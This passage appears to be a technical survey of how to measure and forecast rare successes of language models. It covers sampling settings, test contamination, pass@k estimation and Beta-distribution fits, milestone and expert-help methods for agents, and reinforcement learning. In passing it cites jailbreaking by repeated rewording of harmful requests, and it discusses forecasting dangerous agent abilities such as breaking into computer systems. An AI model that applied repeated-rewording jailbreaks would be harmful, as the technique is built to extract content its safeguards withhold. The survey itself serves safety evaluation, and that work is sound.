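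The table shows the effect on two invented 50-token answers, where each step has one right token and one wrong one. In the easy answer, every right token has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1. The hard answer is the same except that one right token has a probability of 0.001.

| Settings | Easy answer | Hard answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.00004 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.36 | 0.00037 |
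| Temperature 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.00048 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.00029 |
| Temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 more than doubles the success rate for the easy answer and divides the rate for the hard one by almost nine. Top-p truncation makes the easy answer certain and the hard one impossible, so a million samples would not contain the hard answer.

Truncation can also create a sudden jump in the measured solve probability. Suppose the probability of that one difficult token rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 as models grow. Under top-p 0.95, the measured solve probability stays at zero until the token's probability passes 0.05, then jumps to 5%. PassUntil is meant to remove such artefacts.

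It is uncertain how often truncation blocks a right answer. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often truncation would have prevented five open models from producing the next token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. This happened for 18% of tokens with top-k 10, 8% with top-k 50 and 4% with top-p 0.95. These percentages may overstate how often truncation blocks a right answer in code, because code is probably more predictable than prose and a problem may have other right answers that truncation leaves available.

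High temperatures can be just as damaging. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), Mistral 7B's success rate with one try was 40% at temperature 1, 27% at 1.4 and 0.7% at 2. Individual problems may respond differently from the average. Wu and colleagues report that some hard problems are solvable only at certain temperatures, and that combining 12 temperatures raised the share of problems solved by 7.3 percentage points over using one. Some of their evidence is weak, though. In their worked example, a model passed twice in 1,024 tries at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even if the model were equally likely to solve the problem at both temperatures, two passes would both occur at the same temperature half the time.

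Reporting the temperature and top-p value may not be enough for others to repeat a measurement, because the result also depends on which is applied first. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) notes that three common software packages apply temperature before truncation. In that order, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 expanded the typical top-p set from two tokens to about 90,000, whereas truncating first would have left the set unchanged. Garcés Arias and colleagues also warn that a package's default settings can add truncation the user did not request.

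Every model must be sampled with the same settings, but the same settings can affect models differently. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), top-p truncation at temperature 1 clearly helped Llama-3.1-8B but made no detectable difference to Mistral-7B. Hu and colleagues don't report their temperature or truncation settings, although their task scaling law assumes temperature 1 with no truncation.

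### Prompts and answer formats

Changing the prompt can alter both the level and the slope of a scaling curve. Suppose a small model writes its answer in the required format 1% of the time and a large model does so 90% of the time, and a clearer prompt raises these rates to 50% and 99%. If nothing else changes, the small model's solve probability increases 50-fold and the large model's only 1.1-fold, so much of the apparent growth with size disappears.

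Hu and colleagues gave the models no worked examples for HumanEval and four for each BIG-Bench task. For Emoji Movie, the examples included reasoning written by GPT-4. Hu and colleagues don't report results for other prompts, so it isn't known how much these choices affect their curves. Stroebl and colleagues also list sensitivity to prompts as a limitation of their false-pass measurements. Repeating the small models' measurements with several prompts would show how much the curves depend on the wording.

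### Test problems in the training data

A model may succeed because it saw the solution in training. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for HumanEval solutions. It found that models did much better on problems whose solutions resembled something in their training data. According to *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), the search found 12.2% of HumanEval in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack, or about 20 and 31 problems. *The Stack* (2022) had already reported HumanEval problems in every Python subset it tested.

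Hu and colleagues trained their code family on StarCoder data, which comes from the Stack, and took 65% of the second family's training text from the Pile. The StarCoder data may have been free of HumanEval solutions by then, but the researchers don't report checking either collection.

Leaked solutions could distort a forecast even if every model had the same training text, because larger models gain more from them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. A single copy brought almost every model's loss on the test solutions below 3.59, the estimated irreducible loss for models trained without any copies. Scores fell to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which showed that the models had memorised the solutions.

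With ten copies or fewer, test scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. But those scores came from one answer per problem at temperature zero, so they could not reveal an increase in solve probability from 0.00001 to 0.001. PassUntil would detect such an increase, and its users could mistake it for skill. Contamination can also distort the problem-level forecasts, because they use the loss on reference answers, which even one copy clearly affected.

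Sampling at temperature 1 gives some protection against contamination. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by up to a factor of 40 at high contamination, compared with about a factor of two at low contamination. One unusual token can easily derail a long memorised solution. The protection is weaker for short answers, such as dates and film titles.

Hu and colleagues trained their larger models on more data, which also made exposure to a leaked solution more likely. The smallest model was trained on 0.72 billion tokens and the largest on 49 billion. If a solution appeared once in a much bigger collection from which these tokens were drawn, the largest model would be 68 times as likely to have been trained on it. Scores would then rise with model size partly because of exposure to the answers.

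### Models that differ in more than size

Besides the training data, the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update) also changes along these families. It rises from 0.33 to 5.51 million tokens, and the number of updates rises from 2,196 to 8,900. Hu and colleagues chose the batch sizes from experiments and used the same peak learning rate throughout. These choices are reasonable because the best batch size depends on the model, but a setting that suits one model size better than another will still distort the curve.

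Small differences in training quality greatly affect rare successes, because an answer's probability falls exponentially as the total loss over its tokens rises. If poor training settings raise that loss by 5%, an answer with a probability of 0.5 becomes 3% less likely, while one with a probability of 0.00001 becomes 44% less likely. A training flaw that is barely visible in the loss or in an ordinary test score can therefore nearly halve a PassUntil score.

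Repeated training runs would show how large this variation is. Small models, where the variation matters most, take little compute to retrain. The 2.4B model, the largest in its family, took about 4,600 times as much training compute as the smallest, so ten more runs of the smallest would have used about 0.2% of the compute that trained the 2.4B model.

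## What does the extra resolution cost, and when is a pass-or-fail score better?

Suppose a model has a 0.0001 probability of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems in one attempt. An ordinary test takes one answer per problem, or 164 in all. PassUntil keeps sampling until an answer passes, which takes about 10,000 answers per problem, or 1.64 million in all. Waiting for ten passes per problem gives a more accurate estimate but takes about 16.4 million answers.

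The computation needed depends on the size of the model and the length of its answers. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one. If answers average 200 tokens, generating 1.64 million of them takes about as much computation as training the same model on 110 million tokens. Hu and colleagues trained their smallest model on 720 million tokens, so the measurement would add about 15% to that model's training computation. It would add more than 15% to the hardware time, because hardware is less efficient when it generates text one token at a time. Grading also takes time. If each program takes a second to test, 1.64 million programs take 19 days on one processor, although the work is easy to split. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens per answer would have to generate 33 billion tokens for the same number of answers.

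### Most of the answers go to the hardest problems

Suppose each answer has a 0.1 probability of passing on half of the 164 problems and a 0.0001 probability on the other half. Sampling until each problem has one pass takes about 820 answers for the easier half and 820,000 for the harder half, which contributes only 0.1% of the average score.

An evaluator who wants only the average needs far fewer answers. On the test where every problem has a solve probability of 0.0001, 100,000 answers spread evenly (about 610 per problem) will yield around ten passes. That is enough to estimate the average with a typical error of about a third, using a sixteenth of the answers needed to get one pass per problem. Forecasters who fit a single curve to the test average need only this estimate, so PassUntil's full sampling is worthwhile only for those who need a separate estimate for each problem.

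As a compromise, an evaluator can assume that the solve probabilities across a test follow a common distribution with a few parameters, and estimate those parameters from all the answers together. Even a problem with no passes then contributes information. Researchers have developed this approach mainly to predict pass@k.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers passes. For a problem with solve probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The pass@k of a test is the average over its problems.

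Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, gave the standard way to estimate it. They sampled $n = 200$ answers to each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no pass. This estimate is unbiased. The simpler method of substituting the observed pass rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives results that are too low on average. For a problem with $p = 0.01$, the true pass@100 is 0.63, but the simpler method averages 0.55 with 200 answers.

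The unbiased formula works only when $k$ is no larger than $n$, so measuring pass@10,000 directly takes at least 10,000 answers per problem. The result also depends on temperature. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which raises the chance that one of them is right.

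### Why a whole test improves more slowly than any one problem

On a single problem, each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt has failed by $1-p$, so the failure rate falls exponentially as $k$ grows. But Brown and colleagues found that for a whole test, minus the log of the average pass@k often falls only as a power law, $k^{-b}$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how both can be true. (The scaling here is in the number of attempts by one model, not in model size.)

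The simplest case is a test whose solve probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

On average, 10% of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, and 1% after 99. A problem with $p = 0.5$ has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts. The average falls slowly because the problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts are mostly those with a solve probability below about $1/k$, and there are always some harder ones left.

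The general result concerns the density of solve probabilities near zero, meaning how thickly the problems are packed there. If the density is close to $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ for small $p$, then for large $k$

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a power law in $k$ implies a density of this shape. An even spread has $b = 1$, and ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share tenfold. With $b = 0.5$, very hard problems are more common, and ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by a factor of only 3.2. With $b = 0.15$ the factor is 1.4.

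Schaeffer and colleagues checked this using results from seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law. They found the same pattern in data on jailbreaking, in which someone rewords a harmful request many times until a model complies. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the exception. It complied with every request within the allotted attempts, and because it had no very hard cases, its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

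Any finite test must eventually behave like this if the model can solve every problem in it, because once $k$ is far above $1/p$ for the hardest problem, no harder problems remain to slow the average's improvement. If the model can never solve some of the problems, pass@k levels off below 100% instead. So the power law holds only over a limited range of $k$, and an evaluator who extends it further is guessing about problems the model has not yet solved.

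### Predicting pass@k from fewer answers

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, set out to predict pass@k when $k$ is much larger than the number of answers per problem. The usual method is to estimate pass@k for each small $k$, plot the results on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. They object to this for several reasons:

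- The points come from the same answers, so they are not independent. On a problem with both passes and failures, the estimate of pass@1 completely determines the estimate for every other $k$.
- The estimates are more precise for some values of $k$ than for others, but ordinary regression treats them all alike.
- Some tests don't follow a power law.
- A power law normally appears only at large $k$, which a small budget cannot reach.

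The last problem can be serious. Suppose the unsolved share of a test is $0.9/k + 0.1/k^{0.2}$. It falls from 1 at $k = 1$ to 0.15 at $k = 10$, and extending a straight line through those points on log-log axes gives a forecast of 0.0036 at $k = 1{,}000$. The true value is 0.026, about seven times as high, because by then the slowly shrinking second term makes up most of the total.

Their alternative is to assume that the solve probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For each problem, the evaluator records the number of attempts and passes, then chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make all the counts together most probable. The prediction follows directly:

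$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\,\beta)}$$

Here $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function, and $\alpha$ is also the power-law exponent $b$. For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4.5$ give an average solve probability of 0.1, a pass@100 of 80% and a pass@10,000 of 98%. If every problem had a solve probability of 0.1, 100 attempts per problem would solve nearly all of them.

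Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the evaluator divides samples among problems. The evaluator samples next from the problem with the fewest passes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. With a large enough budget, the evaluator gets one pass on every problem, as in PassUntil with $r = 1$, and then starts collecting a second. The main difference from PassUntil is that sampling can stop whenever the budget runs out, because the fit also uses problems with no passes yet.

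The best way to divide a fixed number of answers among problems depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the ideal number of answers to a problem is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$, which is largest at $p = 1/(2k)$. To estimate average accuracy ($k = 1$), the evaluator should therefore focus on problems that the model solves about half the time. For pass@1,000, the most useful problems are those it solves about once in 2,000 attempts, and a problem it solves once in a million should get only about a fourteenth as many answers. A rule that always picks the hardest problem can therefore waste answers on nearly impossible problems.

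### How well the predictions hold up

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests for which other researchers had already collected 10,000 attempts each. With a total budget of 10,000 attempts, or about 78 per problem on a set of 128, their predictions were much closer to the measured pass@k than those from straight-line fits or the cruder distribution fit in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For some models, the mean squared error was more than ten times lower.

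The comparison with straight-line fits is probably a little unfair. Those fits often predicted pass rates above 100%. The formula that Kazdan and colleagues give for the straight-line method makes the pass rate itself a power of $k$, which can grow without limit. Brown and colleagues applied their power law to minus the log of the pass rate, so it cannot predict a rate above 100%.

Most of the gain seems to come from the Beta fit rather than the sampling rule, whose benefit the researchers found hard to isolate on real data. On 64 synthetic problems with an average of four answers each, replacing the cruder fit with the Beta fit cut the typical error in pass@1,000 from 17 percentage points to 0.4, and adding the sampling rule cut it to about 0.2. This was an easy case, though, because the researchers had spread the solve probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a Beta distribution,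 and the true pass@1,000 was about 99.9%.

A more important weakness is the assumption that no problem has a solve probability of zero. Under a Beta distribution, pass@k always approaches 100% as $k$ grows. If the model can never solve half of the problems, the correct limit is 50%, and the prediction will be too high. A version in an appendix allows for some problems to be impossible. But sampling can't prove that a particular problem is impossible, because failures only put an upper bound on its solve probability.

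*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, without such assumptions, a fixed number of attempts generally does not determine pass@k for much larger $k$. Sampling the hard problems more often doesn't solve this. For example, suppose 30% of problems have no pass after 100 attempts each. Even if we ignore sampling error, that fact alone is consistent with anywhere from 0.0006% to 30% of problems remaining unsolved at $k = 1{,}000$. The full record of passes may narrow this range.

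The approach is safer when it extrapolates less far. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of up to four Beta distributions to five answers per problem and predicted measures of success over 60 attempts. Their average errors on three groups of tests were 4.8, 6.6 and 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points when they put the observed pass rates straight into the formulas. Once the number of answers reached $k$, the direct unbiased estimates were more accurate than the fitted ones. For a test with 30 problems and five answers to each, their confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

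### Forecasting and choosing training data

These fits predict what the same model will do with more attempts. Forecasting a larger model still requires measuring several small models to see how the distribution changes with size. Ordinary pass-or-fail scores are usually good enough if the small models score well above chance. The extra resolution is worth the extra compute when their scores are near zero.

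Bits-per-byte takes less compute but needs a reference answer. It is essentially the length-adjusted loss that Bhagia and colleagues used. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the usual scores on 30 benchmarks. The paper defined signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, and noise as the variation in one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, both divided by the average score. When the ratio of signal to noise is high, differences between models are large compared with random fluctuation.

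In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the usual score (accuracy, exact match or pass@1) and the second is for bits-per-byte. The ranking column gives the share of pairs of training datasets that rank in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models. The last column gives the relative error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's score.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs ranked correctly | Forecast error |
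|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 → 25.1 | 74% → 96% | 9.2% → 7.9% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| Jeopardy (factual questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

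Bits-per-byte helps most on programming and mathematics, where small models rarely produce a fully correct answer. Ranking the datasets by small models' exact-match scores on GSM8K was slightly less accurate than chance. Bits-per-byte improved the ranking on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced the forecast error on 73%.

These figures overstate how useful bits-per-byte is to someone who wants a pass rate. Heineman and colleagues compare small and large models on the same score, so their results show that bits-per-byte on small models predicts bits-per-byte on large ones. That prediction still has to be converted to a pass rate. They also did not try repeated sampling, which would have reduced some of the noise in the pass-or-fail scores without changing what those scores measure.

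Repeated sampling cannot remove all the noise in scores, because they also vary from one checkpoint to the next. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points. Averaging the final checkpoints of the small models to smooth out this variation reduced the error in bits-per-byte forecasts on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

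### Ranking finished models

Bits-per-byte is less suitable for comparing models from different developers because it depends on the tokenizer, though many researchers treat it as independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that the score combines the number of tokens the tokenizer produces per byte with the number of bits the model uses per token. Pass-or-fail grading avoids the problem because it depends only on the finished answer.

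Average accuracy over a few answers per problem is a sensible way to rank models that succeed reasonably often. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) found that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few answers, and it recommends a Bayesian estimate of the solve probability with an interval around it. If the evaluator starts by treating all possible values as equally likely, this estimate ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so its practical advantage is the interval.

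The choice of $k$ can also change whether one model looks better than another. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a model before and after further training on tasks from five business settings. The success rate on a single attempt rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the setting. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Ranking them by whether they can ever solve a task would therefore hide an improvement that a customer would notice immediately.

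### Detecting small changes

Detecting an improvement at very low success rates takes many sampled answers. An evaluator needs about 235,000 answers from each model, or 1,400 per problem on HumanEval, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average solve probability from 0.01% to 0.02% on a fixed set of problems. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes at most 60 answers per problem.

That calculation covers only the randomness in a model's answers. If the evaluator wants to know whether one model is better at programming in general, the choice of problems is a second source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and calculates how large the gap between two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval must be to be statistically significant.

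| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| One answer per problem, overall scores only | 11 points |
| Many answers per problem, overall scores only | 8 points |
| One answer per problem, compared problem by problem | 8 points |
| Many answers per problem, compared problem by problem | 2–4 points |

Comparing models problem by problem helps because similar models tend to do poorly on the same problems. Repeated answers help because prediction noise was larger than data noise on most of the tests Wang examined. In one comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance, to 3.5.

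A few dozen answers per problem capture most of this benefit, after which data noise dominates. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each. When they treated the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks, the standard error was 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073. Similarly, 1.64 million answers to HumanEval give precise information about its 164 problems but rather little about programming problems in general. This limitation is more severe for the 20-question sets that Hu and colleagues used to look for accelerated emergence.

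### Deciding whether a model is good enough to use

Most people who use a model want the first answer to be right. Pass@k can mislead them about what they will get, because it assumes that someone can pick out the right answer from $k$ attempts. In Chen and colleagues' study, a version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts and the unit tests identified the successes. When the researchers instead picked the answer with the highest average log probability per token, without using the tests, the rate was 44.5%.

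Users also care about consistency, which average accuracy doesn't show. A model with 90% accuracy might always solve nine tasks out of ten and never the tenth, or it might solve every task nine times out of ten. In the first case, a user who has seen the model solve a task can rely on it to solve that task again. In the second, the model has only a 35% chance of solving a given task ten times in a row. Evaluators measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. This requires repeated sampling, but tens of answers per problem are enough to tell these two cases apart.

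Hu and colleagues' objection to partial credit is strongest for tasks where only a complete answer is useful. A proof with a missing step doesn't establish its theorem, and a script that transfers most of a database before crashing may be worse than no script. For some other tasks, such as writing a draft that a person will correct anyway, a nearly right answer is still useful.

The improvements that PassUntil can detect are often too small to matter in practice. If a model's solve probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, a forecaster learns something important about the trend, but a person who asked the question once a day for ten years would still probably never see a right answer. The same rise matters much more to someone who can check answers automatically, since the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts goes from about 10% to 63%. If each attempt costs a cent to generate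 and check, the expected cost of a solution drops from $1,000 to $100.

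## Does the approach carry over to agents, further training and dangerous abilities?

A developer would want to foresee a dangerous ability before any model has it reliably. Suppose four successive models can complete some harmful task with solve probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0032, 0.056 and 0.24. If the developer makes 20 attempts with each model, the first two will most likely score zero, and the third has a 32% chance of scoring zero. The first clear sign may come from the fourth model, which succeeds about a quarter of the time. The four probabilities lie on a straight line on the log-minus-log plot, so a developer who had measured the first two accurately could have forecast the others.

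Such a warning requires several things:

- a test that stands in for the dangerous ability, with a grader that almost never passes a failed attempt
- enough attempts to see some passes from models that are still too weak to be dangerous
- a trend that continues up to the larger model, since accelerated emergence would make the forecast too low
- small models with the same tools and further training that the larger one will have in use
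- a forecast that reaches far enough ahead to leave time to act.

Hu and colleagues' forecasts, which reached 2.5 times the compute of the largest model they fitted, would give little notice.

### When one attempt takes hours

Many of the abilities that worry developers, such as breaking into computer systems, involve agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can use tools, see the results and choose their next step. If one attempt takes two hours, 100,000 attempts take about 23 years of machine time. An evaluator could finish in just over a week by running a thousand at once, but at $5 an attempt, testing one model on one task would cost $500,000. If the evaluator instead ran 100 attempts for $500 and none passed, the result would show only that the solve probability is probably below 3%.

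Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed two substitutes. The milestone method splits a task into stages that the agent must pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it passes, and multiplies the rates. For the earlier stages, the evaluator can use a solution written by a person or one of the agent's own successful attempts.

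Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that splitting a task this way never increases the variance of the estimate, provided that the solve probability is the product of the stage rates. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact one. The reduction can be large. If an agent passes each of three stages 10% of the time, its solve probability is 0.001. With 100 full attempts, the typical error is more than three times the true value, and there is a 90% chance of seeing no passes. With 100 attempts at each stage, which takes about the same work if the stages are equally long, the typical error is 54% of the true value.

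### When multiplying the stages misleads

The product can still be badly wrong. In all four invented cases below, an evaluator tests three stages, each from a starting point that a person prepared, and finds a pass rate of about 10% for each.

| What happens in full attempts | Product of stage rates | True solve probability |
|---|---|---|
| The stages are independent and there is only one route | 0.001 | 0.001 |
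| One attempt in ten begins with a good plan, which helps at every stage | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| The agent's own work is untidier than the prepared starting points, so it passes stages two and three only 2% of the time | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| A further 2% of attempts succeed by a route that skips the second stage | 0.001 | 0.021 |

In the second case, an agent with a good plan passes each stage 90% of the time and an agent without one passes 1% of the time. A full attempt keeps the same plan throughout, so its chance of success is about $0.1 \times 0.9^3$. When the evaluator tests the stages separately, the agent draws a new plan for each one, which hides the connection between stages. Starting each stage from the agent's own successful attempts would fix this, because those attempts mostly contain good plans. It would also fix the third case, but not the fourth.

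Højmark and colleagues found errors of the fourth kind in practice. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as following puzzles through a series of folders. They started each stage from the agent's own successful attempts. When they required a successful full attempt to include every milestone, submitted correctly and in order, the milestone estimates were good for nine of the ten tasks. When they checked only the final answer, as most users would, the true success rate exceeded the estimate's 97.5% upper limit on seven tasks.

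*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using small models and two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the digits one place to the left, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three models trained on the operations separately performed each almost perfectly. But when a problem required a sequence of two to four operations, none of the three passed once in 9,600 attempts. Multiplying the separate success rates would have predicted nearly 100%. Conversely, models that had practised the second operation only inside sequences almost always failed it on its own, yet solved some complete problems. These tests isolate single operations instead of starting an agent partway through a task, so they show the danger of splitting a task too finely more than a flaw in milestones themselves.

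### Expert help

Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which the agent fails even with milestones. At each step, the evaluator samples several proposals from the model and sorts them by the probability the model gives them. An expert then picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the $i$-th proposal multiplies the estimated solve probability by

$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

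which is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picks the first, first and third proposals in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/48.

Guidance produces rare successes without thousands of attempts, but the penalty for using it has little to do with how rare those successes were. If every proposal at a step would have worked, the estimate should stay the same, but the formula still halves it. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing a greeting, would halve it again. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no way of converting the amount of help into a solve probability can work for all tasks, because an easy task with enough trivial steps will need as much recorded help as a hard one.

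| Task | Right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating a volume of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Editing and rerunning a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The expert estimate for the doubling task equals one half to the eighth power, and the task has eight milestones. Only the last row of the table resembles the rare successes that the methods are meant to estimate. The milestone estimate there was about 30 times too low, though three passes in 100 attempts give only a rough measure of the true rate. In a safety test, underestimating the success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. They didn't test how either method's bias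 changes as models improve.

### When every stage fails

An agent may pass none of the milestones in a test. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies if the agent keeps trying, which depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose it has a 1% chance of passing each of four stages per attempt and makes 100 single-stage attempts in total. Its chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, and 1.8% if it keeps its progress.

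If each failure erases all progress, ten failures at each of four stages are therefore enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that 1% limit for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than from the prepared starting points, which the test cannot check.

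### Fine-tuning brings abilities forward

Further training can make a model succeed at a task that it previously failed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when larger models would start to succeed without such training. They described accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls to some point $E$, and rising in a straight line after that:

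$$\text{Accuracy} = A\,\max(E-L,\,0) + B$$

Fine-tuning on examples of the task moved $E$ to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed, and more examples moved it further. The forecasting method follows from this:

1. Fine-tune several checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples, $D$.
2. Fit a curve for how the starting point moves, $E = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

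Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. When they left out the later checkpoints, they could still forecast the starting point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tests.

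However, an error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for APPS, a hard programming test, the researchers estimated that Meta's Llama 2 models would start to succeed at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta never trained such a model.

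Forecasting from fine-tuned models complements PassUntil because it relies on different evidence. Snell and colleagues treated the Llama 2 models' APPS scores of 0.04% and 0.16% as failure, but repeated sampling could show whether those scores reflect a real trend. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, often several hundred, and the researchers warn that it may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. For a dangerous ability, the results after fine-tuning are also a warning, since anyone able to fine-tune a model could gain the ability earlier than forecast for models without fine-tuning.

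### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Most of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model samples a group of answers to a problem, a grader marks them, and training makes the passing answers more likely. In a common version called GRPO, each answer's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer fails, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 answers per group, 81% of groups contain at least one pass when the solve probability is 0.1, but only 0.16% do when it is 0.0001.

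Researchers disagree about whether this training mostly makes existing solutions more likely or also produces new ones. They usually test this by comparing pass@k before and after training. If the model before this training (the base model) matches the trained model when both get many attempts, it could already produce the solutions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that base models overtook the trained models as $k$ grew on every mathematics benchmark it tested, and on one they led by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every $k$. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder effect on factual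 questions, where the trained models' advantage shrank as $k$ approached 256.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from tasks unlike those in pretraining. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles in a programming language they invented. The base model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it. They then rewarded the model for each unit test its program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model fully solved under 1% of problems, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that long training produced successes on tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it was given.

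But a model with a pass@128 of zero may still have a small chance of solving a problem. Sun and colleagues' 12,800 failures are compatible with an average solve probability of up to about 0.0002. Their training sampled 768 answers per step, so a probability of 0.0001 would have produced a pass about every 13 steps. Ordinary training made no progress, which suggests the probability was even lower or occasional passes taught the model too little. Sampling until the first pass would help distinguish these explanations.

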